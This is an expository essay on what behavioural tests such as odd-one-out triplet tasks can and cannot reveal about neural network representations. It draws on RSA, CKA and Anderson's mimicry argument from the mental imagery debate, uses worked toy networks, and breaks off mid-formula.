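# What behavioural tests can and cannot show about a neural network's internal representations

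## What a behavioural test of representation is

In a behavioural test of representation, researchers give two systems the same inputs, compare their responses, and draw conclusions about what happens inside each system between input and response. Psychologists have long used this method to study people, whose inner states they cannot observe directly. More recently, researchers have applied it to artificial neural networks, which are programs made of many simple numerical units whose connections are adjusted during training. They reason that a network whose responses match people's may also represent things as people do.

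The odd-one-out task is a good example. A participant looks at three photographs and picks the one least like the other two. The choice is easy for a cat, a dog and a candelabra, but hard for a knife, a table and a candelabra. *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations* (Hebart, Contier and colleagues, 2023) includes 4.70 million such choices by 12,340 people recruited online. The photographs come from THINGS, a database covering 1,854 kinds of nameable object. Participants don't rate similarity on a numerical scale, so differences in how people use such a scale don't affect the results. The choices still cover less than half of one per cent of the 1.06 billion possible triplets of these objects.

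People also disagree with one another, which limits how well any model can predict their choices. Hebart and colleagues put this limit, called the noise ceiling, at about 68 per cent. Guessing gives 33 per cent, so the usable scale runs only from 33 to about 68 per cent. When the same person saw a triplet again shortly afterwards, the comparable figure was about 86 per cent, which suggests that a good part of the disagreement is between people. A network that matches "human" choices in this dataset therefore matches the pooled choices of people who differ.

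### How activations become a choice

Many vision networks cannot answer the question at all. A network trained to name the object in a photograph outputs names, so the experimenter has to work out an odd one on its behalf. Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022), in *Human alignment of neural network representations*, fed each photograph to the network and recorded the activations of one layer, that is, the list of numbers its units produce. They treated each list as a vector $x_i$ and computed the cosine similarity of every pair:

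$$S_{ij} = \frac{x_i \cdot x_j}{\|x_i\|\,\|x_j\|}$$

The pair with the highest value counts as the most similar, and the photograph left over is the odd one out. Accuracy is the share of triplets on which this choice matches the human choice. The evaluation is zero-shot because nothing in the procedure is fitted to human responses.

Suppose a layer had only two units, with activations (4, 1) for the cat, (4, 3) for the dog and (1, 3) for the candelabra. The cosine similarities are 0.92 for cat and dog, 0.82 for dog and candelabra, and 0.54 for cat and candelabra. The cat and dog are the most similar pair, so the candelabra is the odd one out.

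This yields a single answer, while people spread their answers over the options. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, therefore turn the similarities into probabilities:

$$p(a\ \text{is odd}) = \frac{\exp(S_{bc}/T)}{\exp(S_{ab}/T)+\exp(S_{ac}/T)+\exp(S_{bc}/T)}$$

The temperature $T$ sets how random the choices are. A low value makes the network nearly always pick the photograph outside the closest pair, and a high value brings the three probabilities close to one third each.

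Networks that accept both text and images can take the test directly, making the choice themselves. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) attaches the picture to a written question asking which of three numbered objects is least similar to the other two, and counts the first whole number in the reply as the answer. A network might not give the same answer under both procedures, so anyone who claims that "the model agrees with people" should specify which procedure was used.

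### Representation and readout

The following notation distinguishes the two procedures. Let $x$ be a stimulus, here a triplet of photographs. Its representation $f(x)$ is the internal state that the system produces for $x$ and passes on to later processing. The readout $g$ is the later processing that turns $f(x)$ into a response, so the behaviour is $g(f(x))$.

A person's brain carries out both $f$ and $g$, and the experimenter observes only the final choice. In the cosine procedure, the network computes $f$ and the experimenter writes $g$. When the network is asked in words, it computes both. A behavioural match is agreement between $g_N(f_N(x))$ for the network and $g_H(f_H(x))$ for people, on a stated set of inputs and by a stated measure. The match is evidence about $f$ and $g$ together, so any conclusion about $f_H$ alone requires an assumption about $g_H$.

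The analyst partly decides where $f$ ends and $g$ begins, because a network with many layers can be cut after any of them. In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) compared 162 models and cut each at its penultimate layer because it is closest to the behavioural output. For networks trained to classify ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, Muttenthaler and colleagues computed accuracy from both the penultimate and the final layer and reported the better result. They also preferred cosines to plain dot products because cosines nearly always gave similar or better accuracy. These choices are reasonable, but each can only raise the reported match.

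The readout can greatly change the result of a behavioural test. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) reports results for SigLIP, a network trained on images and text, on triplets judged in the context of other images. The original network agreed with people on 47 per cent of trials. A model of the choice that was built on the same network but ignored the context agreed on 58 per cent, and one that used the context agreed on 68 per cent. Someone who saw only the first figure would think SigLIP's representation much less human-like than someone who saw only the last.

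By contrast, a degree of freedom is anything in the system or the analysis that can vary without changing the test's result. The temperature $T$ is a degree of freedom if the test measures only accuracy, because raising it flattens the probabilities but does not change which choice is most likely. A test cannot distinguish two systems that differ only in its degrees of freedom, so it helps to list them before interpreting a match.

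### Three claims that a match is used to support

Researchers use behavioural matches as evidence that two systems give the same responses, have the same representational geometry, or work by the same mechanism.

The test directly checks only the claim about responses, and only for the stimuli in the sample. The result also depends on which behaviour the experimenter picks, because a network can get better at one human skill without coming closer to human choices on another. Muttenthaler and colleagues found that a network's accuracy at naming ImageNet photographs had almost no correlation with its odd-one-out accuracy (r = 0.099).

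Representational geometry is the pattern of distances between a system's representations of different stimuli. Inferring geometry from choices requires an assumption about how the system uses its representations to choose. Muttenthaler and colleagues explicitly assume that if a person picks the candelabra as the odd one out, the cat and the dog are closer to each other in that person's concept space than either is to the candelabra. That follows if people choose by finding the closest pair among their full representations, but not if they ignore part of what they represent, such as colour or size, when judging similarity. Choices can't be inferred from geometry alone either. Two systems could have identical distances between all 1,854 objects and still answer differently, because one bases its choice on every unit and the other on a few.

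Mahner and colleagues provide some evidence that a match can leave out much of a model's geometry. They broke each model's table of similarities into 50 dimensions and measured how consistently each dimension recurred in the other models. The more widely shared half of a model's dimensions predicted 42 per cent of human choices, and the less shared half predicted 37 per cent, not far above guessing. Yet the less shared half contributed about as much to the model's own similarity structure as the other half.

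The claim about mechanism is stronger still, because it requires the same steps from stimulus to response. A model can predict responses very well without describing those steps. Avitan and Golan observe that basic research in computational neuroscience often assumes that a network whose representations better predict behaviour or brain activity is also a better model of the mechanism behind the data. A model fitted by Hebart and colleagues is a counterexample to any such general rule. It assigns 66 numbers to each of the 1,854 objects and predicted 64 per cent of choices, within about four points of the ceiling, but it takes no image as input. As Avitan and Golan point out, such a model cannot handle a new photograph and does not explain how the representations arise.

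### What "the same representation" can mean

Suppose one could record the activations of both systems. There would still be a decision to make about what counts as the same. Put one system's activations in a matrix $X$, with a row for each photograph and a column for each unit, and the other's in a matrix $Y$ with the same rows. Assume for simplicity that both have the same number of units. The usual grades of sameness, from strict to loose, are these:

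| Equal up to | Relation | What the two systems still share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing (identical) | $Y = X$ | Every activation of every unit |
| Reordering of units | $Y = XP$, with $P$ a permutation | Each unit's responses across the photographs |
| Rotation (or reflection) | $Y = XU$, with $U^{\mathsf T}U = I$ | All lengths, angles and distances between photographs |
| Any invertible linear map | $Y = XA$, with $A$ invertible | Whatever a linear readout can recover |

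Researchers often add uniform rescaling, the multiplication of all activations by one positive number, to the rotation grade.

In the toy layer, swapping the two units or rotating the activations leaves all three cosines unchanged, so the candelabra is still the odd one out. Tripling the second unit changes the result. The cat becomes (4, 3), the dog (4, 9) and the candelabra (1, 9). Dog and candelabra are then the closest pair, with a cosine of 0.95 against 0.87 for cat and dog, and the cat is the odd one out. Dividing the second unit by three undoes the change, so the two layers are equal up to an invertible linear map. A fixed cosine readout gives different answers for the two layers, but the answers match if the second layer's readout first divides the second unit by three.

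*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) sets out the argument over which grade to use. The case for the loosest grade is that the next layer can compensate for any invertible map. If the activations change from $X$ to $XA$ and the following weights change from $W$ to $A^{-1}W$, their product is still $XW$, so the network's output stays the same.

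They give two reasons for stopping at rotation and uniform rescaling. The first is that the loosest grade, which allows any invertible linear map, can be uninformative. When a layer has at least as many units as there are photographs, and the photographs' activation vectors are linearly independent, some invertible map will turn its activations into those of any other such layer. With the THINGS photographs, this happens in layers with 1,854 or more units. The second is that size carries information. Networks trained from different random starting points develop similar large principal components (the directions along which activations vary most), and an index that ignores all invertible maps misses this similarity. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) adds that batch normalisation, a common step that rescales each unit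 separately, is an invertible linear map that changes how a network behaves.

For behavioural comparisons, the right grade depends on the readout we allow. A fixed cosine readout matches the grade that treats representations as the same if they differ only by rotation and rescaling. If we first transform the activations with a linear map fitted to human responses, the test moves towards the loosest grade.

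### Comparing geometries: RSA and CKA

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares the geometry of two systems' representations without pairing up their units. For each pair of stimuli, the analyst computes how much the first system's two activity patterns differ, most often as one minus their correlation, and enters the result in a table with a row and a column for every stimulus. The analyst then makes the same table for the second system and correlates the two. Since the size of the tables doesn't depend on the number of units, RSA can compare a brain area with a network layer, or either of them with behaviour. Muttenthaler and colleagues compared networks with behaviour, using data from 20 people who had arranged 118 photographs on a screen so that distance reflected dissimilarity, which gives 6,903 pairs to correlate. Because the human table comes from behaviour, it still includes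 the human readout. The measure determines which differences between systems RSA ignores. Euclidean distances stay the same under any rotation. Correlations stay the same when units are reordered but can change under other rotations, because they subtract each pattern's average across units, and a rotation can alter that average.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) condenses the comparison into one number between 0 and 1. It needs the same stimuli in both systems but allows different numbers of units. After subtracting from each column of $X$ and $Y$ its mean, the analyst forms $XX^{\mathsf T}$ and $YY^{\mathsf T}$, two tables of dot products between stimuli. CKA multiplies them entry by entry, adds up the results and divides by the overall size of the two tables. In its common linear form this comes to

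$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\|Y^{\mathsf T}X\|_F^2}{\|X^{\mathsf T}X\|_F\,\|Y^{\mathsf T}Y\|_F}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. Rotation and uniform rescaling leave the value alone, while stretching a single unit generally changes it. Kornblith and colleagues showed that CKA could match up corresponding layers of networks trained from different random starts where earlier indexes failed, though similarity scores of this family have faults of their own, such as rising with a network's width and depth.

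### What neuroscientists require of a representation

A high RSA or CKA score means that two systems organise a set of stimuli similarly, but it does not establish that either system represents a particular feature, such as whether an object is edible. Neuroscientists have faced the same question about brain recordings for decades. In *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026) sort the evidence neuroscientists accept into four kinds. Let $s$ be the feature of interest, $r$ the neural response and $n$ the other features of the situation. Entropy, $H$, is the uncertainty about a variable, and mutual information, $I$, is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another.

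- Sensitivity, $I(s;r)/H(s)$, is the share of the uncertainty about the feature that the response removes. It is 1 if one can read the feature off the response without error.
- Specificity, $I(s;r)/H(r)$, is the share of the response's variability that the feature accounts for.
- Invariance, $1 - I(n;r \mid s)/H(r \mid s)$, is high when other features make no difference to the response once the feature of interest is held fixed.
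- Functionality means that later processing uses the response as a source of information about the feature.

Their example is a brain response that might represent the ripeness of an apple. If the experimenter uses only apples that turn red as they ripen, a response to colour will look like a response to ripeness. Including apples that can be green when ripe separates colour from ripeness. The THINGS photographs pose the same difficulty on a larger scale, because different kinds of object also tend to differ in colour, texture and shape. A network could group the foods by those features rather than because they are food.

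Unlike the other three, functionality cannot be established by statistics alone. A brain area may carry information about ripeness merely because activity spills over into it from elsewhere. The strong evidence comes from intervening on the response and observing a change in behaviour. For example, experimenters stimulated motion-sensitive neurons in monkeys and shifted the direction of motion that the animals reported.

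Pohl and colleagues accept that behavioural research alone can identify features to which a representation must be sensitive and reveal failures of invariance. They also accept that whatever drives a person's choice is functional. But behaviour alone cannot measure specificity, which requires measuring the variability of the response itself. The point about functionality holds for the people in the odd-one-out comparison. For the network, it depends on whether the network or the experimenter supplied the readout. If the network answers a worded question, something inside it drove the answer, though we cannot tell from the answer which layer or units did. If the experimenter computed cosines, the formula used every unit in the layer, including any that the network's own later layers ignore.

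## Why a perfect match leaves the representation open

In the toy layer, tripling one unit changed the odd one out, and dividing that unit by three in the readout changed it back. Psychologists met the same difficulty in the 1970s when they tried to infer the form of mental images from people's responses. In *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, Anderson (1978) showed that for almost any theory of how people represent and process something, one can build another theory with a different representation and the same predictions about behaviour.

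### The imagery debate

Most people say they can picture a letter and turn it round in their minds. Both sides of the debate over mental imagery accepted that people have this experience but disagreed about the internal code behind it. Some psychologists thought the code was like a picture, an array of points laid out in space. Others thought it consisted of propositions, abstract statements that can be true or false and that follow explicit rules of formation. A proposition is distinct from the sentence that expresses it, since a sentence and its French translation can express the same proposition.

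Much of the evidence for mental pictures came from response times. Lynn Cooper and Roger Shepard showed people rotated letters, some normal and some mirror-reversed, and asked which were which. The further a letter was from upright, the longer people took. Image theorists concluded that people were rotating a mental picture through the positions in between. Stephen Kosslyn found that people took longer to confirm a detail of an object when he told them to imagine the object small, and he inferred that mental pictures have limited resolution.

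Anderson had argued for propositions in a 1973 book with Gordon Bower, but by 1978 he found the arguments on both sides weak. Some propositional theorists held that people need an abstract code to get from pictures to words. Anderson replied that, by the same reasoning, people would need another code to get from pictures to the abstract one, and so on without end. He also found a propositional explanation for each finding about images that he examined. For instance, people who imagine an object small might activate fewer propositions about it. Kosslyn and his colleague James Pomerantz called that explanation ad hoc. But the picture-based explanation's limited grain was ad hoc too, because a smaller picture could just as well have a finer grain. In both explanations, the prediction came almost entirely from an added assumption about processing rather than from the format.

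### The proof

Anderson divides a cognitive model into three processes. Encoding, $E$, turns a stimulus $S$ into an internal code. Transformation, $T$, turns one code into another. Decoding, $D$, turns a code into a response. In the notation $g(f(x))$, encoding belongs to $f$ and decoding to $g$, while transformation can belong to either, depending on where the analyst separates $f$ from $g$.

Now take a rival model with different codes. Let $h$ be a rule that translates each of the original model's codes into one of the rival's, and let $h^{-1}$ translate back. Both rules must be computable, which means that some step-by-step procedure could carry them out. The rival's processes are then

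$$E^* = h \circ E, \qquad T^* = h \circ T \circ h^{-1}, \qquad D^* = D \circ h^{-1}$$

where $\circ$ means that the process on the right happens first. One can follow a single stimulus through both models:

1. The original encodes $S$ as $I_1 = E(S)$. The rival encodes it as $h(I_1)$.
2. The original transforms $I_1$ into $I_2 = T(I_1)$. The rival translates $h(I_1)$ back into $I_1$, applies $T$ and translates the result, which gives $h(I_2)$.
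3. The original responds with $R = D(I_2)$. The rival translates $h(I_2)$ back into $I_2$ and applies $D$, so its response is also $R$.

In symbols, each $h^{-1}$ cancels the $h$ before it:

$$D^*(T^*(E^*(S))) = D\,h^{-1}\,h\,T\,h^{-1}\,h\,E\,(S) = D(T(E(S)))$$

If the original model needs more transformations, the second step repeats. If it combines several stimuli, or a stimulus with a memory, the combination counts as one more code. The argument holds for any stimulus $S$, so the two models give the same response to every stimulus. This is mimicry, in which two systems with different representations give the same responses because their processing compensates for the difference.

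Two calculators give a simple example. One stores positive numbers as they are and multiplies them. The other stores their base-2 logarithms (the power to which 2 must be raised to give the number) and adds those. For 8 × 4, the first computes 32, while the second adds 3 and 2 to get 5 and prints $2^5$, which is also 32. Here $h$ is the logarithm. The second calculator gets 5 by addition alone, although the formula for $T^*$, read literally, would have it convert 3 and 2 back into 8 and 4, multiply them and take the logarithm of 32.

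Kornblith and colleagues describe a matrix that a network's next layer can undo, which is the special case in which $h$ is an invertible linear map. Anderson's $h$ need not be linear, so his result lets representations differ more than any of the usual standards of sameness allow. Suppose someone gave each of the 1,854 THINGS photographs a unique random code and added a table at the start of the readout that restored the original codes. All the odd-one-out choices would stay the same, but the representational geometry would be random. So unless the readout is restricted, even a perfect match is no evidence about geometry.

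### Rotated letters in two codes

Anderson applied his argument to Cooper and Shepard's letters. In his picture model, the code is a grid of filled and empty cells that copies the display. In each unit of time, the model rotates the grid by a small angle about its centre. When certain features show that the letter is upright, the model compares the grid with a stored letter and answers "yes" if they match closely enough.

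Anderson's propositional model describes an R as six line segments that meet at numbered points. Some propositions give the segments' shapes and lengths, and others give the angles between them. One proposition names a reference point halfway up the stem, and five more give the direction from there to each of the other points. The upright values below are Anderson's, in degrees anticlockwise from horizontal, and the other two columns follow from them.

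| Point on the R | Upright | Turned 90° clockwise | Upright mirror image |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top of the stem | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| Start of the curve | 63 | 333 | 117 |
| Where the curve meets the leg | 0 | 270 | 180 |
| Foot of the stem | 270 | 180 | 270 |
| Foot of the leg | 315 | 225 | 225 |

Suppose each step is 10 degrees. To bring the turned R upright, the propositional model adds 10 to all five directions nine times, going back to 0 when a direction reaches 360. The lengths, the shapes and the angles between segments stay the same. The picture model turns its grid 10 degrees, nine times. A letter 40 degrees from upright takes four steps in either model, so both predict that people will take longer over letters that are further from upright. Both can also tell an R from its mirror image, because three of the five directions differ once the letter is upright.

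The translation $h$ in this example is a procedure that reads lines and angles off a grid. Taken literally, $T^*$ would require the propositional model to redraw the grid, turn it and read it again at every step, but changing five numbers has the same effect. Anderson concludes more generally that a process can be simple even if the formula for it is complicated. On decoding, he cautions that a rough comparison works in either code here because an R and its mirror image are so different. If people had to distinguish very similar shapes, the theorist would have to adjust the propositional comparison until it gave the same similarity results as the grid comparison.

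Kosslyn and Pomerantz had objected that nothing about propositions makes rotation gradual. With propositions, a half turn should be especially easy, since one could reverse every relation, swapping right for left. Yet people take longer to mentally rotate an object by 180 degrees than by 45. Anderson answered that nothing about pictures makes rotation gradual either, since a computer can turn a grid by 180 degrees in one step as easily as by 10. Theorists have to add the small steps as a separate assumption whether they prefer propositions or pictures.

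### Response times

To mimic the rotation results, a rival has to match the timing as well as the answers. It goes through the same sequence of steps as the original, so it is enough for each step to take as long as its counterpart. Under the literal formula, a rival's step consists of a translation back, the original transformation and a translation forward. The times have to satisfy

$$t^*(h^{-1}) + t^*(T) + t^*(h) = t(T)$$

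where $t$ is the time a process takes in the original and $t^*$ the time it takes in the rival. Anderson therefore has to assume that the rival carries out $T$ faster than the original does and also translates quickly. If the original needs 20 milliseconds per step, the rival might spend 5 on translating back, 10 on the transformation and 5 on translating forward. Knowing what neurons can do in that time might rule this out, but he thought that nobody knew enough about it in 1978. He also thought that the assumption was seldom necessary in practice, because theorists can usually find a simpler $T^*$, like the one that changes five angles.

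Many comparisons between people and networks don't use timing. An odd-one-out score, for example, counts people's choices but doesn't include their response times. An ordinary feedforward network, in which activity passes once from input to output, performs the same number of operations for every photograph, so a difficult triplet takes it no longer than an easy one.

### Whether the translation exists

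The proof requires the rival theory to give different codes to any two stimuli that the original encodes differently, a condition Anderson calls preservation of internal distinctions. Once two stimuli have the same code, no later process that works only from that code can tell them apart. The rival may make extra distinctions. If the two sets of codes correspond one to one, each theory can mimic the other. Anderson believed that this holds between propositions and a combination of pictures and words, because propositions can express everything in a picture.

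He also gives a general recipe for $h$: take a code, find a stimulus that would produce it, and encode that stimulus with the rival's encoding. The recipe is computable if both encodings are primitive recursive functions, a very large class for which one can set a limit on the computation in advance. Anderson found it hard to imagine that the brain computes anything outside this class. A rival model that stores a copy of the stimulus and leaves all the work to later processes always meets the condition.

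Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, replies that the theorem does not support Anderson's conclusions. He lists five fallacies. The one closest to the proof is the belief that an invertible function connects the corresponding states of rival theories. The others are that behavioural data cannot distinguish rival models, that propositional models deserve equal credibility because they can account for the data behind image models, that propositional descriptions are parsimonious, and that image models are useless for research until they are fully explicit. Hayes-Roth maintains that differences in representation can change performance qualitatively, and that analogue models of imagery, in which the code varies continuously with what it represents, apparently differ from others in this way.

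His point about the invertible function is strong when a theory specifies what its code leaves out. In one of Anderson's examples, a description places one part of a chessboard "beside" another without recording which is on the left. A picture of the whole board records this, and no function can recover it from the description. Someone who reliably remembers which part was on the left can't be relying on that description alone. But a propositional theorist can easily add "left of" to the description, and then a function can again translate between the two. So the objection works against particular theories, but much less well against propositions as a format.

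When a study compares a network with people on a fixed set of photographs, a translation between their codes is almost guaranteed to exist. If each system gives every photograph a different code, a table pairing the two sets of codes is enough. The table doesn't cover photographs outside the set, so the rival needs a general rule to mimic responses to new ones. A network can also mimic people on a limited test when Anderson's condition fails. For example, one that discards colour will match people's choices perfectly if colour didn't affect those choices.

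### Whether the compensating process is plausible

The proof guarantees that at least one compensating process exists, but not that it is simple. The process is very simple for the rotated letters, but for the random codes it is a table with 1,854 entries that would need a new entry for every new photograph. Few people would believe that a brain or a network works that way. The compensation therefore has to be judged case by case.

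Zenon Pylyshyn, a leading critic of picture theories, published an attack on Anderson's argument in 1979 and restated his case in a talk, Pylyshyn (1988), in *Rules and Representations*. Two theories are weakly equivalent, in his terms, if different mechanisms produce the same outputs from the same inputs. Strong equivalence also requires the same internal steps. He imagines two theories that predict the same response times. In one, the theorist calculates the times from an equation, while in the other, they depend on how many operations the model performs. He argues that any psychologist would prefer the second theory, and that psychologists therefore already treat response times as evidence about internal processes. *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* reports that he called the main evidence of this type "relative complexity evidence". It also says that when rival models behave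 alike, only indirect evidence about the states between input and output could favour one of them.

Pylyshyn's criterion rules out some rivals, such as an equation that assigns a time to each angle without turning anything. But both of Anderson's letter models pass, because each performs nine operations for a letter at 90 degrees. In his proof, Anderson builds a rival that goes through a matching sequence of steps, so counting steps can't distinguish it from the original model.

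The timing may not reflect the code. For Pylyshyn, in *Seeing and Visualizing*, the central problem of imagery research is to separate what people know or intend from the constraints of their mental machinery. He describes unpublished studies in which Ian Howard dropped metal rings behind a screen and asked people to catch them by poking a rod through a hole. People timed their pokes as if the rings fell at a constant speed, and faster if they were heavier. Real rings accelerate, at a rate that doesn't depend on their weight. People who imagine a falling ball may likewise reproduce what they believe about falling, and they may turn an imagined letter gradually because they know that real objects turn gradually. In that case the response times would show what people believe about rotation, whichever code they use.

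Anderson replied to both critics in *Further arguments concerning representations for mental imagery* (1979). He had already considered a related complaint in the 1978 paper, that image theorists predicted the results while propositional theorists only adjusted their models afterwards. Anderson thought image theorists had often reached their predictions by intuition. When they had derived one properly, they had also used assumptions about processing, so a correct prediction supported the representation and the process together. He thought it acceptable to adjust a theory, since every current theory was wrong somewhere, and he would abandon one only for a rival that explained the data much more simply. This is a good defence of propositions as a format, but in making it Anderson concedes that a correct prediction supports an image model whose processes are specified.

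Whether mimics arise in practice is a separate question. Some researchers argue that large neural networks are converging on a single shared representation. If brains converge on it too, systems that behave alike will usually have similar internal representations, even though the proof allows for mimics. Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025) question this in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, arguing that the best code for a system depends on its constraints, and that brains and artificial networks have quite different ones. They leave open which biological constraints matter. Researchers can also look for mimics directly by training networks to behave alike and then comparing their internal representations.

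### Whether this is ordinary underdetermination

In any science, more than one theory can fit the available data, which philosophers call underdetermination. Pylyshyn sees no reason for psychologists to worry about it more than physicists do. A claim about the mind can be well defined, and true or false, before anyone knows how to test it. The mere possibility of a rival theory that nobody has formulated also doesn't show that a question has no answer.

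Anderson's problem is worse than the usual one because more data of the same type won't help. He gives a recipe for building a rival model that agrees with the original even on stimuli that nobody has shown yet. However, his result covers only behavioural evidence, and every complete model can still be refuted. For example, both of his letter models would have failed if people had taken no longer to respond to letters that were further from upright.

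There may well be a fact about which code people use, as Pylyshyn insists, even if their responses can't reveal it. Anderson himself had some sympathy with the view that the distinction between two such models is almost meaningless. That view suits someone who only wants to predict responses, but not someone who wants to know a network's representational geometry, because a change of code can alter the geometry. Even a decisive test between pictures and propositions might have missed the right answer. *Are Theories of Imagery Theories of Imagination?* (Thomas, 1999) considers a third, little-known family of theories, based on perceptual activity.

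### What else could decide

Anderson looked beyond behaviour to physiology, parsimony and efficiency for help. He thought it would be unreasonable to doubt the picture theory if someone found a grid of activity in the brain in the shape of an imagined object, but he considered such a discovery unlikely. The evidence of the time was much less direct. The right half of the brain seemed better at spatial tasks and the left half at verbal ones, which could mean that each half stores a different code, or that each has its own procedures for working on the same propositions. An experiment by Patterson and Bradshaw pointed to different procedures. People learned faces in the same way throughout, yet the right hemisphere had the advantage when the test faces were easy to tell apart from the learned ones, and the left when they were hard.

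Later brain imaging came closer to the evidence Anderson had in mind. Kosslyn (1994) reports activity in the medial occipital cortex, a visual region at the back of the brain, during imagery. Large and small imagined objects produced different centres of activity even though the task was the same. That result fits a spatial code well, but it doesn't establish that later processing uses the activity as a picture. Pylyshyn denies that mental images are laid out like the image on the retina, and argues that examining a mental image is very different from looking at a display. Researchers can record and change any activation in an artificial network, so the evidence Anderson lacked is available for the network's side of the comparison.

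Anderson thought parsimony might show how many codes people have. If people use a single abstract code, the same laws should govern memory for pictures and memory for words. Anderson and Paulson found that faces and verbal descriptions interfered with memory in much the same way, which favours one code. Cooper and Podgorny found that people recognised polygons with 24 points as fast as polygons with 6. If matching words does slow down with complexity, that difference favours two codes. Anderson doubted the polygon evidence because the experimenters had moved more of the points in the incorrect versions of the complex polygons, so people could detect the change while remembering a smaller share of the shape.

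Anderson proposed three codes on grounds of efficiency, one each for spatial, verbal and abstract information. He expected evolution to have favoured specialised codes for the same reason that the programming language LISP, which originally had only lists, gained others in a later version. INTERLISP added arrays and some facilities for text strings because lists handled gr

id-like information and text poorly. Efficiency also counts against some mimics. A single-code model that matches complex pictures quickly and complex verbal material slowly has to leave capacity unused whenever it handles words. But people disagree about how to measure a brain's efficiency, and Anderson noted that parsimony favoured a single code. Even if researchers settled the number of codes, he saw little hope of establishing by these means that any of them was a picture or a proposition.

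### When the responses differ

A mismatch is also hard to interpret. Feather and colleagues point out that if $g(f(x)) \neq g'(f'(x))$, then $f$ differs from $f'$, or $g$ from $g'$, or both. The toy layer gives an example of each possibility.

| Representation | Readout | Odd one out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | Cosines | Candelabra |
| Second unit tripled | Cosines | Cat |
| Original | Triple the second unit, then cosines | Cat |
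| Second unit tripled | Divide the second unit by three, then cosines | Candelabra |

Suppose people choose the candelabra and a network chooses the cat. The network could be choosing the cat because its representation is stretched, as in the second row, or because it has the same representation as people but a different readout, as in the third. In the last row, both the representation and the readout differ from the original, but the differences cancel and the responses match.

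The inequality also assumes that each system always gives the same response to the same stimulus. People don't, so a few disagreements between people and a network may arise only because human choices vary. A mismatch is informative only if it is larger than the mismatch between two groups of people.

Feather and colleagues hold that a model of a whole organism must match the organism's behaviour, so a reliable mismatch is enough to reject the model. But a model of one brain area may represent things much as that area does even if its overall behaviour is nothing like a person's.

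To find out whether the representation or the readout causes a mismatch with human choices, a researcher has to hold one of them fixed. This is fairly easy with a network, because the researcher can keep the activations and test whether any of a range of readouts removes the mismatch. If none does, the representation doesn't hold the information needed to reproduce the human choices in a form those readouts can use, though a more powerful readout might still extract it. Experimenters can't change the readout in people while keeping the representation fixed, so they can only change the task and assume that the representation stays the same.

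## Networks that behave alike and differ inside

Mimicry is easy to build into artificial networks, and two very small ones are enough to show it.

### Two networks that add

Both networks receive two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and output their sum. Each has two hidden units between input and output, and the activity of those units is its representation. In Network A, the first unit computes $3x_1$ and the second computes $x_2$. The output is a third of the first unit plus the second. In Network B, the first unit computes $3x_2$ and the second computes $x_1$, and the output combines them in the same way. Both networks output $x_1 + x_2$ for every input, so no behavioural test can tell them apart.

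The table gives the squared distances between their representations of three stimuli, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1).

| Network | Hidden units | Readout weights | (1, 0) to (0, 1) | (1, 0) to (1, 1) | (0, 1) to (1, 1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | $(3x_1,\ x_2)$ | 1/3, 1 | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| B | $(x_1,\ 3x_2)$ | 1, 1/3 | 10 | 9 | 1 |

The closest pair is (1, 0) and (1, 1) in A, but (0, 1) and (1, 1) in B. Correlating the two sets of distances, as in RSA, gives −0.32. Three pairs are too few for that number to mean much, but identical geometries would have given 1.

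This is another example of Anderson's construction, but here the compensating process is not far-fetched. The two networks have the same number of units and the same set of weights in a different order, so neither is a contrived copy of the other.

The same trick works in any network of this type because, as Kornblith and colleagues point out, the readout can undo any invertible linear map. Let $W_1$ hold the weights from input to hidden units, and $W_2$ the weights from hidden units to output. For any invertible matrix $G$, the weights $GW_1$ and $W_2G^{-1}$ give the same output as $W_1$ and $W_2$. To get from A to B, $G$ divides the first unit by three and triples the second. Unlike a rotation, this rescaling changes the distances.

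### How much freedom a linear network has

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, describe every pair of weight matrices that minimises squared error on a set of training data in a linear network (one that only multiplies and adds) with one hidden layer. The result holds whichever algorithm found the weights, provided that the hidden layer is at least as wide as the narrower of the input and output. They distinguish four classes of solution, some of which are subsets of others.

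| Class | What it minimises besides the error | Hidden geometry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General linear | Nothing | Almost free |
| Least-squares | The size of the overall map $W_2W_1$ | Almost free |
| Minimum representation norm | Squared hidden activity plus squared readout weights | Fixed by the training data |
| Minimum weight norm | The sum of all squared weights | Fixed by the training data |

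The freedom in the adding networks comes from the difference $x_1 - x_2$, which is irrelevant to computing the sum $x_1 + x_2$. A and B both carry the difference in their hidden units, and their readouts cancel it. They belong to the two free classes. Their squared weights add up to 11.1, far more than the task requires.

The smallest possible total is 2.8. Network C reaches it with one hidden unit at $0.84(x_1 + x_2)$, the other at zero, and a readout weight of 1.19 on the active unit. Its hidden units don't encode the difference between $x_1$ and $x_2$, so (1, 0) and (0, 1) have the same representation and (1, 1) is the odd one out. The three networks behave identically, but each has a different odd one out. No invertible map can turn C's representation into A's, because A distinguishes two stimuli that C does not. So networks that compute the same function can fail to match on even the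 loosest of the usual grades of sameness.

Braun and colleagues demonstrate this freedom with a network that learns where items belong in a family tree. In one solution from the free classes, the hidden representations of the items form the outline of an elephant. The network still solves the task perfectly, but the similarities between its representations are unrelated to the tree. In solutions with minimum representation norm, items that are close in the tree have similar representations. In solutions with minimum weight norm, the similarities reflect both the tree and the items' arbitrary input codes. In both of these minimum-norm classes, the individual activations can still rotate, but the distances between items cannot change.

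Requiring a network to perform well on new data does not force it into a class with a fixed geometry, because performance depends only on the overall map from input to output. Requiring it to resist input noise doesn't either, for the same reason. Noise added to $x_1$ and $x_2$ passes through $W_2W_1$, which is the same in A, B and C, so it degrades their outputs equally.

Noise in the weights is different. The extra error it causes grows with

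$$\|W_1X\|^2 + \|W_2\|^2$$

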